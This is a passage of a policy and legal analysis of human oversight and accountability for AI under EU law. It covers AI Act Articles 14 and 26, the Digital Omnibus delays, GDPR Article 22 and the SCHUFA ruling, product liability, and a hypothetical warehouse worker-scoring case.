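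The law firm Burges Salmon picked out the demand that designers of high-risk technologies allow for human oversight "at any time". An early draft also called for people to be able to regain control at any time, but the legal affairs committee's report to the full European Parliament uses the more cautious "when needed". Treating oversight and control differently is sensible, because someone can watch a system all day and step in only when there is a reason.

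The committee attached a draft regulation that defines human intervention. If a system, however complex, risks breaking the law or the regulation's ethical principles, whoever deploys or uses it should be able to do at least one of three things: trigger a fail-safe shutdown that causes no new harm, alter or halt its operation, or return it to an earlier state in which it worked safely. Restoring an earlier state is especially useful for a system that keeps learning, because its behaviour may have got worse since the last test, but someone must have saved the earlier version.

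The White Paper gave four examples of human oversight, one of which was a way to switch a system off. The committee's text made some power of this kind a minimum requirement. In another of the White Paper's examples, a bank could let software reject credit card applications as long as a human could review the rejections afterwards. If that system counted as high-risk, the committee's text would also require a way to halt or correct it if its rejections turned out to be discriminatory, so that the bank would not have to fix them one customer at a time.

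The European Parliament committee went further on public authorities. It opposed letting AI make public decisions on its own when they directly and significantly affect people's rights and obligations, and said that AI should never replace humans in issuing court judgments. For these decisions, the committee rejected the expert group's trade-off, in which more testing could make up for less human oversight, and came close to the list of reserved decisions that Muller wanted.

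The committee also regretted that the Commission had left military uses out of the White Paper. The committee wanted military leaders to follow the principles of human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop "and" human-in-command, whereas the expert group had joined the three with "or". People should be able to detect and deactivate a system that goes beyond its mission, and humans should bear full responsibility for using it.

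The European Parliament addressed military uses of AI again in a January 2021 resolution, which also covered health, justice and other public services. Its press release on the vote, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the demand that humans be able to correct or disable AI "in case of unforeseen behaviour". Members called for a ban on "killer robots" and insisted that the decision to select a target and take lethal action must always be made by a human exercising meaningful control. They also said that humans must take the final decision in the courts.

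This time the vote was 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, a much narrower majority than October's near-consensus. The text also covered weapons, mass surveillance, social scoring and deepfakes, so the votes against it don't show that 274 members opposed human control.

People may have only seconds to recognise unforeseen behaviour in an autonomous weapon. This helps explain why, for these weapons, Parliament wanted a human to decide whether to attack and did not consider a stop button sufficient.

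## Human oversight as a legal duty in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and Article 26(2) obliges deployers to find suitable people to oversee them. Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force in July 2026, six days before the original start date, and postponed both until at least December 2027.

### What the provider must build

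Paragraph 1 of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them for as long as they are in use. A program that checks the system's output therefore cannot replace the human overseer, although the overseer may use one as an aid.

Paragraph 2 requires human oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital running software for adult scans on children. Oversight is especially important for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. A provider therefore cannot excuse poor software by saying that a doctor will check the results.

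Under paragraph 3, the right amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. For example, software that reads scans might hide its finding until the doctor has recorded her own, but only the hospital can enforce a limit on how many scans one doctor reads in a shift. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before it sells the system, so it sets some of the rules for workplaces it may not know first-hand.

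### What the overseer must be able to do

Paragraph 4 concerns the person who does the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables this person to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
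- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

Article 14 retains only one part of human-in-command, the power not to use the system. The individual overseer holds this power, not only the directors, which is closer to what the EESC wanted for workers in 2017. But it covers particular situations and not the decision to introduce the system. Elsewhere in the Act, lawmakers made that decision for a few uses by banning them, regardless of any human oversight. The European Commission's overview of the Act now lists nine prohibited practices, including emotion recognition at work.

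The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities, so a provider may argue that its system does not need every one of them.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it, so the wording is weaker than it looks. A doctor may know that people trust software too much and still do so herself at the end of a long shift. If the law requires only awareness, a short training video might be enough to comply.

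### Two people for every face match

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. No other paragraph of the article specifies a number of overseers.

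The word "separately" is important. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 out of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 of the 100 gets past both of them. If one reviewer can see that the other has already said yes, or if both struggle with the same faces, as many as 10 may get through. In that worst case, the second reviewer adds no protection.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A stadium looking for banned fans, if national law allows this at all, would then need two reviewers, while the police outside might need only one. Risk hardly justifies this difference, because the police can arrest someone, while the stadium can only turn him away. Article 26(10) provides a partial safeguard for searches of recorded footage by prohibiting the police from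 taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

### The deployer's part

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Each condition addresses a different problem. A hospital clerk trained to use diagnostic software still lacks the competence to question a diagnosis. An experienced radiologist who has never used the software lacks training. A junior doctor who needs permission to disagree with it lacks authority, and one who has 200 scans to read and nobody to ask for help lacks support.

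Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

Organisations may treat these duties as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for evidence of oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for a system, but not whether that person has ever overruled the system or would get into trouble for doing so.

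### What the law leaves open

The Act does not define how many errors an overseer must catch for oversight to be "effective" under Article 14. It also sets no minimum time per case and, outside biometric identification, no required number of overseers. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.

Lawmakers had reasons not to set numerical requirements for human oversight. High-risk systems include software that marks exams and software that helps surgical robots, and no single review time would suit both. A required error detection rate would be hard to check in live use, because somebody would first have to find out which outputs were wrong.

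However, the Act creates a duty to make oversight possible without a clear duty to show that it works. A strict authority could argue that "effectively" and "necessary support" imply that overseers must have enough time to look into each case. That reading seems reasonable, but companies cannot be sure that a court would accept it.

The provider could use its instructions to fill the gap, because deployers have to follow them. If the instructions limited each reviewer to 40 cases a day, an inspector could check whether the deployer kept to that limit. But the product would then cost more to run than one from a competitor that only told customers to review outputs carefully.

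### A human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class

Since these duties apply only to high-risk systems, companies have a reason to argue that their own system is not one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave little room for the argument that a system is not high-risk because it only advises and a human decides. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and a human reviewer does not change that purpose. The Commission adds that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

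Article 6(3) exempts systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk because they do only minor work, such as preparing a file or improving something a person has already finished. How people work with a system may help its provider show that the system's task is this limited. But requiring human involvement is not enough to obtain the exemption, and a system that profiles people never qualifies.

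In the Commission's recruitment examples, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is still the main input to their decision. Software that checks applicants' backgrounds is high-risk even though a caseworker formally reviews the files, because an employer with many applicants may exclude those with a bad label before the caseworker reviews their files. A tool that only writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but it is high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself.

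Providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. If several components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission would assess them as one system. This includes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several linked steps.

In these examples, the Commission assumes that a person who formally decides may in practice follow the machine's output. This is in tension with Article 14, which relies on such a person as a safeguard. The two positions are consistent only if human review reduces the risk without removing it, in which case the size of the reduction matters a great deal.

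The European Commission's draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk will not be binding even in their final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting it. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and those are more likely to help a company work out how many reviewers it needs.

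### An unfinished standard and a Spanish guide

Engineers often learn from technical standards what a legal requirement means in practice. If the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards for the AI Act.

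The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft covers several matters on which Article 14 gives no detail. According to DIN, it has clauses on reaction time, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically impossible. It also covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act mentions only awareness, and ways to keep the two reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other.

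The draft may help employers less. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that buys a finished system usually does neither, yet the employer decides how many reviewers to hire.

Work on other standards has gone faster. In June 2026 CEN and CENELEC approved their first standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management and also addresses human oversight, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* states that it applies from 14 October as a harmonised standard, which gives it the presumption of conformity.

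To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) made an exception allowing AI standards to skip the final vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry can then be addressed only in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, any objection made to DIN in September that the clause on overload was too weak will not change the first edition.

It matters who is heard when AI standards are drafted, because a technical committee may end up deciding what counts as adequate protection for someone's fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* is a letter from an inquiry into how the Commission oversees AI standard-setting.

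In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), usually recommends human-in-the-loop for high-risk systems, even when they make many decisions. It advises against leaving human intervention until after a decision, because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse. It also says organisations must always consider human-in-command, which the expert group had made one of three options. This advice is stricter than Article 14, and it makes the lack of any rule on review time more serious, because a person who has to approve every decision soon runs short of time.

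AESIA's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode. During tests and training, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable dose for a patient with an insulin pump, and the deployer records whether the doctor notices. The deployer can then measure how many errors a particular overseer catches. The figure will probably be too high, because people who know they are being tested are more alert than usual. AESIA rules out planting errors in live use, where one might reach a patient.

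The standards are still unsettled. AESIA's guide refers readers to Part 1 of the planned standard for human oversight, but by May 2026 the draft of Part 1 covered only logging, as the title page of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Lawmakers gave late standards as one of their main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that member states had been slow to set up authorities, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

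| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In its press release, Parliament describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the Act's main provisions, preventing legal uncertainty and avoiding overlapping rules for machinery.

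Some systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A buyer in 2029 could receive a new copy of an old system that was not designed for human oversight. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so the buyer would not have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26(2) either. Lawmakers wanted to spare providers from redesigning existing products, but the rule also gives firms an incentive to release systems early and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

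The Omnibus also weakened a related duty that applies to AI systems in general. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures that support AI literacy, but not to guarantee any particular level. Article 26(2) still requires that people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training.

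Article 14 will not apply directly to AI in machines. Lawmakers moved machinery to a separate regime to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, and because they thought the sector's specific nature justified its own rules. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

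### Too little simplification, or too little safety

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the Omnibus gave companies more time but little else, and its changes are "more cosmetic than real". She is right that little has changed on oversight. The wording of Article 14 is the same, so in December 2027 providers will face the duty they would have faced in August 2026.

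It is harder to judge whether that duty is excessive, because nobody yet knows what "effective" oversight will require. This uncertainty may be a bigger problem for providers than a strict rule would be. For example, a rule requiring at least ten minutes of review per case could be stricter than the present text and still easier to comply with.

Trade unions object to the changes for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse forklift with an AI system that detects people and triggers the emergency brake. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Because there is no record, nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at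 fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the Omnibus leaves protection against such failures uncertain until 2028, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

The claim about duplication is at least partly right, because the lawmakers themselves list three such mechanisms in the preamble. The argument about limbo needs qualifying. The AI Act's rules for machinery were not due to apply until August 2027. The new date for other products is August 2028, and if the Commission meets its deadline, forklifts will get their AI rules on the same day. In the meantime manufacturers do not know exactly what the rules will be, and workers have no guarantee that the Commission will be on time.

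Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could one day exclude AI-supported braking. The new definition does not seem to, since it covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. It does exclude systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, where nobody's safety is at stake. Borderline products are the main risk, because their classification depends heavily on how the provider describes their purpose.

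The European Parliament and Council instructed the Commission to carry over the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14, and four further articles. A less obvious gap is that these do not include Article 26, under which the employer must choose, train and support the person who oversees the system. The forklift's manufacturer will still have to make the braking system open to human oversight, and other workplace safety laws still apply to the employer.

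### Articles 14 and 26(2) in the warehouse

The system that scores the warehouse's 400 workers falls within a high-risk area because it is used to manage them. The manager's final say does not change this if the scores materially influence her decisions, as Angene notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026). The exemption for minor tasks does not apply either, because automatically scoring people's performance at work is profiling.

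The duties then apply from 2 December 2027, unless the software firm sold the same model earlier and has not significantly changed its design. The company also has to check whether it has become a provider itself. If it bought a program that forecasts parcel volumes and adapted it to score workers, the provider's duties would pass to it because it had changed the program's purpose.

At the design stage, one misuse the software firm can foresee is that supervisors will start to use the scores, which nobody reviews, to hand out the best shifts. It could show the scores only to the manager, and only where there is a proposal to review. It could also block each warning until the manager has opened the worker's record, and tell the company in its instructions how many proposals one person can reasonably handle.

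The firm must then enable the manager to do the five things in Article 14(4):

| The manager must be able to | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | She knows that it cannot tell a slow worker from a broken scanner, and sees when scores fall across a whole shift |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes planted errors, and she learns how many she missed |
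| Interpret the output | She can see what lowered a score, and how far scores normally vary from week to week |
| Disregard, override or reverse it | She can reject a proposal, and withdraw a warning that has already gone out |
| Stop the system safely | She can suspend the scoring, and pending warnings then stay unsent |

Article 26(2) requires the company to ensure that the manager overseeing the system has the necessary competence, training and authority. Competence here means knowing the work well enough to recognise an unfair score, so a human resources officer at headquarters who has never seen the night shift might not qualify. The training must cover this particular system. The manager has authority only if she can reject the system's proposals without asking her own boss, and it would be worth checking whether the company judges her by how many dismissals she approves.

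The company is most likely to fall short on support. Suppose it takes 45 minutes to review a proposal properly, including checking the scanner's fault log and talking to the worker. The manager needs 15 hours a week to review 20 proposals, but 75 hours to review 100, and she has only 40. The company can appoint a second manager or lower the threshold so that the system makes fewer proposals. It could also change nothing and argue that Article 26(3) lets it organise its own staff.

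If the manager discovers that faulty scanners have been producing false scores for months, and the company has reason to believe that the system threatens workers' rights even when used according to the instructions, the company must suspend its use and report the problem.

An inspector would find it hard to tell whether the manager has enough time. If she handles 100 proposals a week and approves 98 of them, the system may nearly always be right, or she may have stopped looking. To find out, the inspector would have to review a sample of the cases again, and even then the Act gives no figure for how many mistakes the manager may miss.

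## Holding someone answerable after the fact

The main attraction of retrospective accountability is that it allows time to examine a particular decision. An inspector may be unable to tell whether the warehouse manager reads the dismissals she approves, but a court can spend months deciding whether one worker's dismissal was right. After a car brakes by itself in half a second, too quickly for anyone to step in, engineers can examine it and a court can order the manufacturer to pay. The prospect of paying also gives firms a reason to take care beforehand, as the EESC argued when it opposed legal personality for robots.

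*Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, defines accountability as answerability, which means that someone has to justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question and judge them. On this definition, a company that answers only to itself is not accountable. The paper describes the AI Act as mostly proactive, meaning that it tells firms in advance how to build and run a system, so people who want redress have to look largely to other laws.

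Redress requires a record of what happened, an explanation that the affected person can understand, a person or firm with a duty to answer, and a remedy. Even with a perfect record, the affected person gets little redress if there is nobody to sue, or if the defendant is willing to answer but the only remedy is an apology.

Even when all four are present, the remedy can come late. In 2016 the Australian government introduced Robodebt, an automated system that compared welfare records with annual tax data and claimed back supposed overpayments. According to *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025), it miscalculated debts and left citizens to prove that they owed nothing. A federal court ruled it unlawful in November 2019 and ordered the government to return the money. By then some people could have been living with a false debt for three years.

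### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

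Companies had an obvious way around this rule. One firm could calculate a score and another could sign the decision. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. Those clients generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score, so OQ could have asked both firms without learning which factors determined hers or how they were weighted.

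The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody complains.

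The judgment applies less clearly to an employer that both runs a scoring system and decides on dismissals. The judges stressed the gap that arises when three parties are involved, and an employer has less excuse for not knowing how its own system works. However, they defined "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.

A commentary published on Mondaq argues that Article 22 does not apply if a bank employee genuinely reflects on the application, but does apply if the employee only appears to. The SCHUFA judgment contains no test for telling the two apart. Misjudging the difference can be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22.

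The rule may change, because in 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. One of them would let companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment. In March, EDRi welcomed the member states' first compromise text, which it said appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February, and the two sides can start negotiating only then (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

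### An explanation that people can use

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending the customer an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. Most people would find that explanation more useful than the source code because they can check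 whether the bill was really unpaid.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. SCHUFA had relied on trade secrecy in its reply to OQ, but after this judgment a company that gives such a reply no longer makes the final decision on what to disclose.

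Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer therefore cannot refuse merely because a manager approved the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Since the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, it may be difficult to rely on Article 86 before then.

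Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but no right to have it reconsidered. Members of the European Parliament had wanted people to be able to get mistakes corrected as well. EUobserver's *AI must have human oversight, MEPs recommend* reports that on 23 January 2020 the internal market committee backed a draft resolution on automated decisions, which said consumers should be able to seek human review of mistakes. The full Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject that February. The GDPR contains a right of this kind for decisions under Article 22, and the Platform Work Directive gives one to platform workers.

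### Logs and incident reports

A company can explain a decision accurately only if it knows what its system did. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the log must contain, including who verified each match. For other high-risk systems, it mainly describes the logs' purposes, such as spotting risks and monitoring operation, and leaves the details to the provider.

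Six months is a short time to keep a log, because someone injured by a defective product generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. By then the company may lawfully have deleted the log. Data protection law partly makes up for this by requiring a company to be able to show that it handled personal data lawfully, which may be hard if it has deleted everything.

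The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so software that rejects women's job applications could cause one without injuring anyone.

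These reports help authorities find faults that affect many people. They are less useful to individual victims, because the provider sends them to the authority and the Act gives victims no general right to read them.

### Who pays, and for what

The AI Act provides for fines but gives victims no right to compensation. The GDPR gives that right to anyone who suffers damage because a company broke its rules. The CJEU held in 2023 that claimants must show actual damage, not just a breach, but that the damage need not be serious.

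For other harms, European institutions have worked on three schemes since 2020:

| Scheme | Whom the victim could sue | What the victim would have to show | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft regulation, October 2020 (never became law) | Operators of AI systems | For high-risk systems, that the system caused the harm; for others, the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise | Death, injury, property damage and serious immaterial harm that causes economic loss |
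| AI liability directive, proposed 2022 (withdrawn) | Anyone at fault, including providers and deployers | Fault, after which courts could presume that it had led to the AI system's output | Whatever national law recognised, which could include discrimination |
| Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Manufacturers, and in some cases importers or sellers | A defect that caused the damage, but no fault | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data |

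Of these, only the Product Liability Directive became law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

Two trade union authors imagined a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague. Suppose that this time the driver does not react in time and the truck breaks the colleague's leg. Under the directive, she can sue the manufacturer without proving that its engineers were careless. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the forklift was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's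 preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function, so a missing record can count against the manufacturer.

Experts may still be unable to reconstruct why a neural network overlooked a person. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, the claimant needs to show only that it is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) regards the presumptions and the disclosure duties as what remains of Europe's attempt to adapt liability law to AI.

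The original plan also included an AI liability directive, which would have extended similar help to claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. The Commission withdrew it from its work programme on 11 February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text, and Bauer notes that no successor has been proposed. There was a reasonable case for withdrawal, because the new product rules already covered software and a directive that only eased the proof of fault would have left every country with its own law on what counts as fault. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, opposed the decision.

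The withdrawal matters most to people who suffer no physical injury. If an employer rejects an applicant because of biased software, she cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive for discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. She has to rely on equality law, data protection law or the ordinary national rules on fault, and no EU law on AI makes it easier for her to prove what happened inside the system.

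### When a human in every decision adds nothing

Article 22 gives companies a reason to involve a person in each decision, because the rule does not apply when human involvement is real, but it is not clear that this person protects anybody.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two causal roles for humans. They define a human in the loop more strictly than the Commission did in 2019, as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. A human on the loop can stop or change a process that runs without her. Baum and Laux observe that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. The oversight in Article 14 is corrective, and in their view it also demands a real capacity to intervene.

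When a signature is mandatory, no decision can take effect without it, however routinely someone signs. If the warehouse manager approves all 100 proposals in a week, each of the resulting warnings and dismissals required her signature. But the outcomes are the same as if no signature had been required, except that the company can now say a human decided.

For this reason Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22. Suppose faulty scanners fail to register one parcel in ten on the night shift. Each file on its own shows a slightly slow worker, and an honest manager might approve it. An overseer who compares shifts would see that the whole night shift slowed down in the same week, and could suspend the scoring for everyone. On Baum and Laux's account, a corrective human can also change what the manager sees on screen, the manager's work or how the company organises that work, for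 example by halving the manager's caseload.

This works only if someone other than the manager oversees the system, or if the manager has time to step back from the individual files. If she approves every proposal and also oversees the system, she is partly checking her own work. Reviewing last month's figures can improve next month's decisions, but by then the people dismissed last month have already left.

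An authority enforces Article 14 of the AI Act, and workers cannot invoke it themselves. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a worker can insist that a human hear their case and reconsider the decision. Article 22 is therefore more useful to someone who has already been dismissed, though good oversight under Article 14 may prevent more wrongful dismissals.

### What a log can prove

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that records often cannot settle the questions a court asks, though accountability after the fact relies on them to do so. A tamper-evident log may be provably unaltered and still not establish the fact the court needs.

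One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene. An ordinary log shows that the system acted and when, but not whether somebody had the authority and enough time to stop it at that moment. More entries of the same kind would not help. Janssen concludes that a record must classify events in legally relevant terms and show how they relate to each other, such as who held which power when.

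In the warehouse, a log might read "proposal 4417 approved, 14:02". To judge whether the manager made a real decision, a court would also want to know that the proposal was for a dismissal and not a warning, what she could see on her screen, how long she had the proposal open, and whether she was free to reject it.

Janssen shows by reasoning through examples that such information is necessary. He has planned an experiment in which panels of experts would try to settle the same questions from three kinds of record, but has reported no results. He also accepts that his criterion may be trivial if companies' existing records contain this information.

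Defenders of retrospective accountability can reply that courts have never relied on logs alone. Courts also hear witnesses, read emails and look at patterns, and a manager who approves 98 per cent of proposals in under a minute each would need to explain why. The law can also use a presumption to count poor records against the company, as the Product Liability Directive does. This reply works well for injuries but is weaker for refusals and dismissals, where no comparable EU presumption exists for AI. Better logging would help there, but it would mean monitoring the manager about as closely as the system monitors the workers.

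### Blaming the nearest person

The record may also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the firms behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

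In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been streaming a television programme and bore some of the blame, but she had not designed the system, which required a person to sit for hours with nothing to do and then react within seconds.

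European policy could create more jobs in which one person takes the blame for an AI system's failures, because every law that requires a named overseer also gives the company someone to name when something goes wrong. The problem gets worse when many people contribute to a system, because the overseer's share of responsibility is the easiest to see and, as Novelli and colleagues explain, it can be impossible to identify each person's share.

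The main reply is that the EU rules place duties on providers, deployers and manufacturers. None of these rules makes an employed overseer personally liable to a victim. Even in the Arizona case, Uber settled with the victim's family.

That answers the objection as far as compensation is concerned. It does not stop an employer from disciplining the manager who signed, or prosecutors from charging her under national law. Her best protection is evidence of the conditions she worked under, such as records of her caseload and her requests for help, and her employer holds most of it.

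Providers and deployers may also blame each other. Constantino thinks Articles 14 and 26 should apply together, so that provider and deployer are jointly responsible for oversight. He warns that a deployer could plausibly deny responsibility if the provider never built in a way to oversee the system. A court would then have to decide whether the deployer should have noticed the omission before buying the product.

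### A dismissed worker's claim

Suppose the warehouse company dismisses a packer in March 2028, when the postponed high-risk rules apply. He handles 900 parcels a shift, but his scanner misses one in ten, so the system counts 810. The system proposes dismissal when the count is below 850. The manager has the proposal open for 40 seconds before approving it.

The packer suspects the scanner played a part in his dismissal and asks the company for his data. The company has a month to reply, but in Germany he has only three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, so he may have to sue before he sees the data. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The article covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which finds that the proposed GDPR changes would weaken workers' data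 rights. EDRi reads the proposal as allowing a company to refuse a request that is not made solely for data protection purposes, which would make it easy to refuse the packer, who wants evidence against his former employer.

The company sends the AI system's logs, which show 810 parcels and the manager's approval but not the scanner fault. The fault is documented in the scanners' maintenance records, which the AI Act's logging rules probably do not cover and which a contractor may have deleted. Without those records, the worker's only evidence is his own account and those of colleagues who use the same scanner model.

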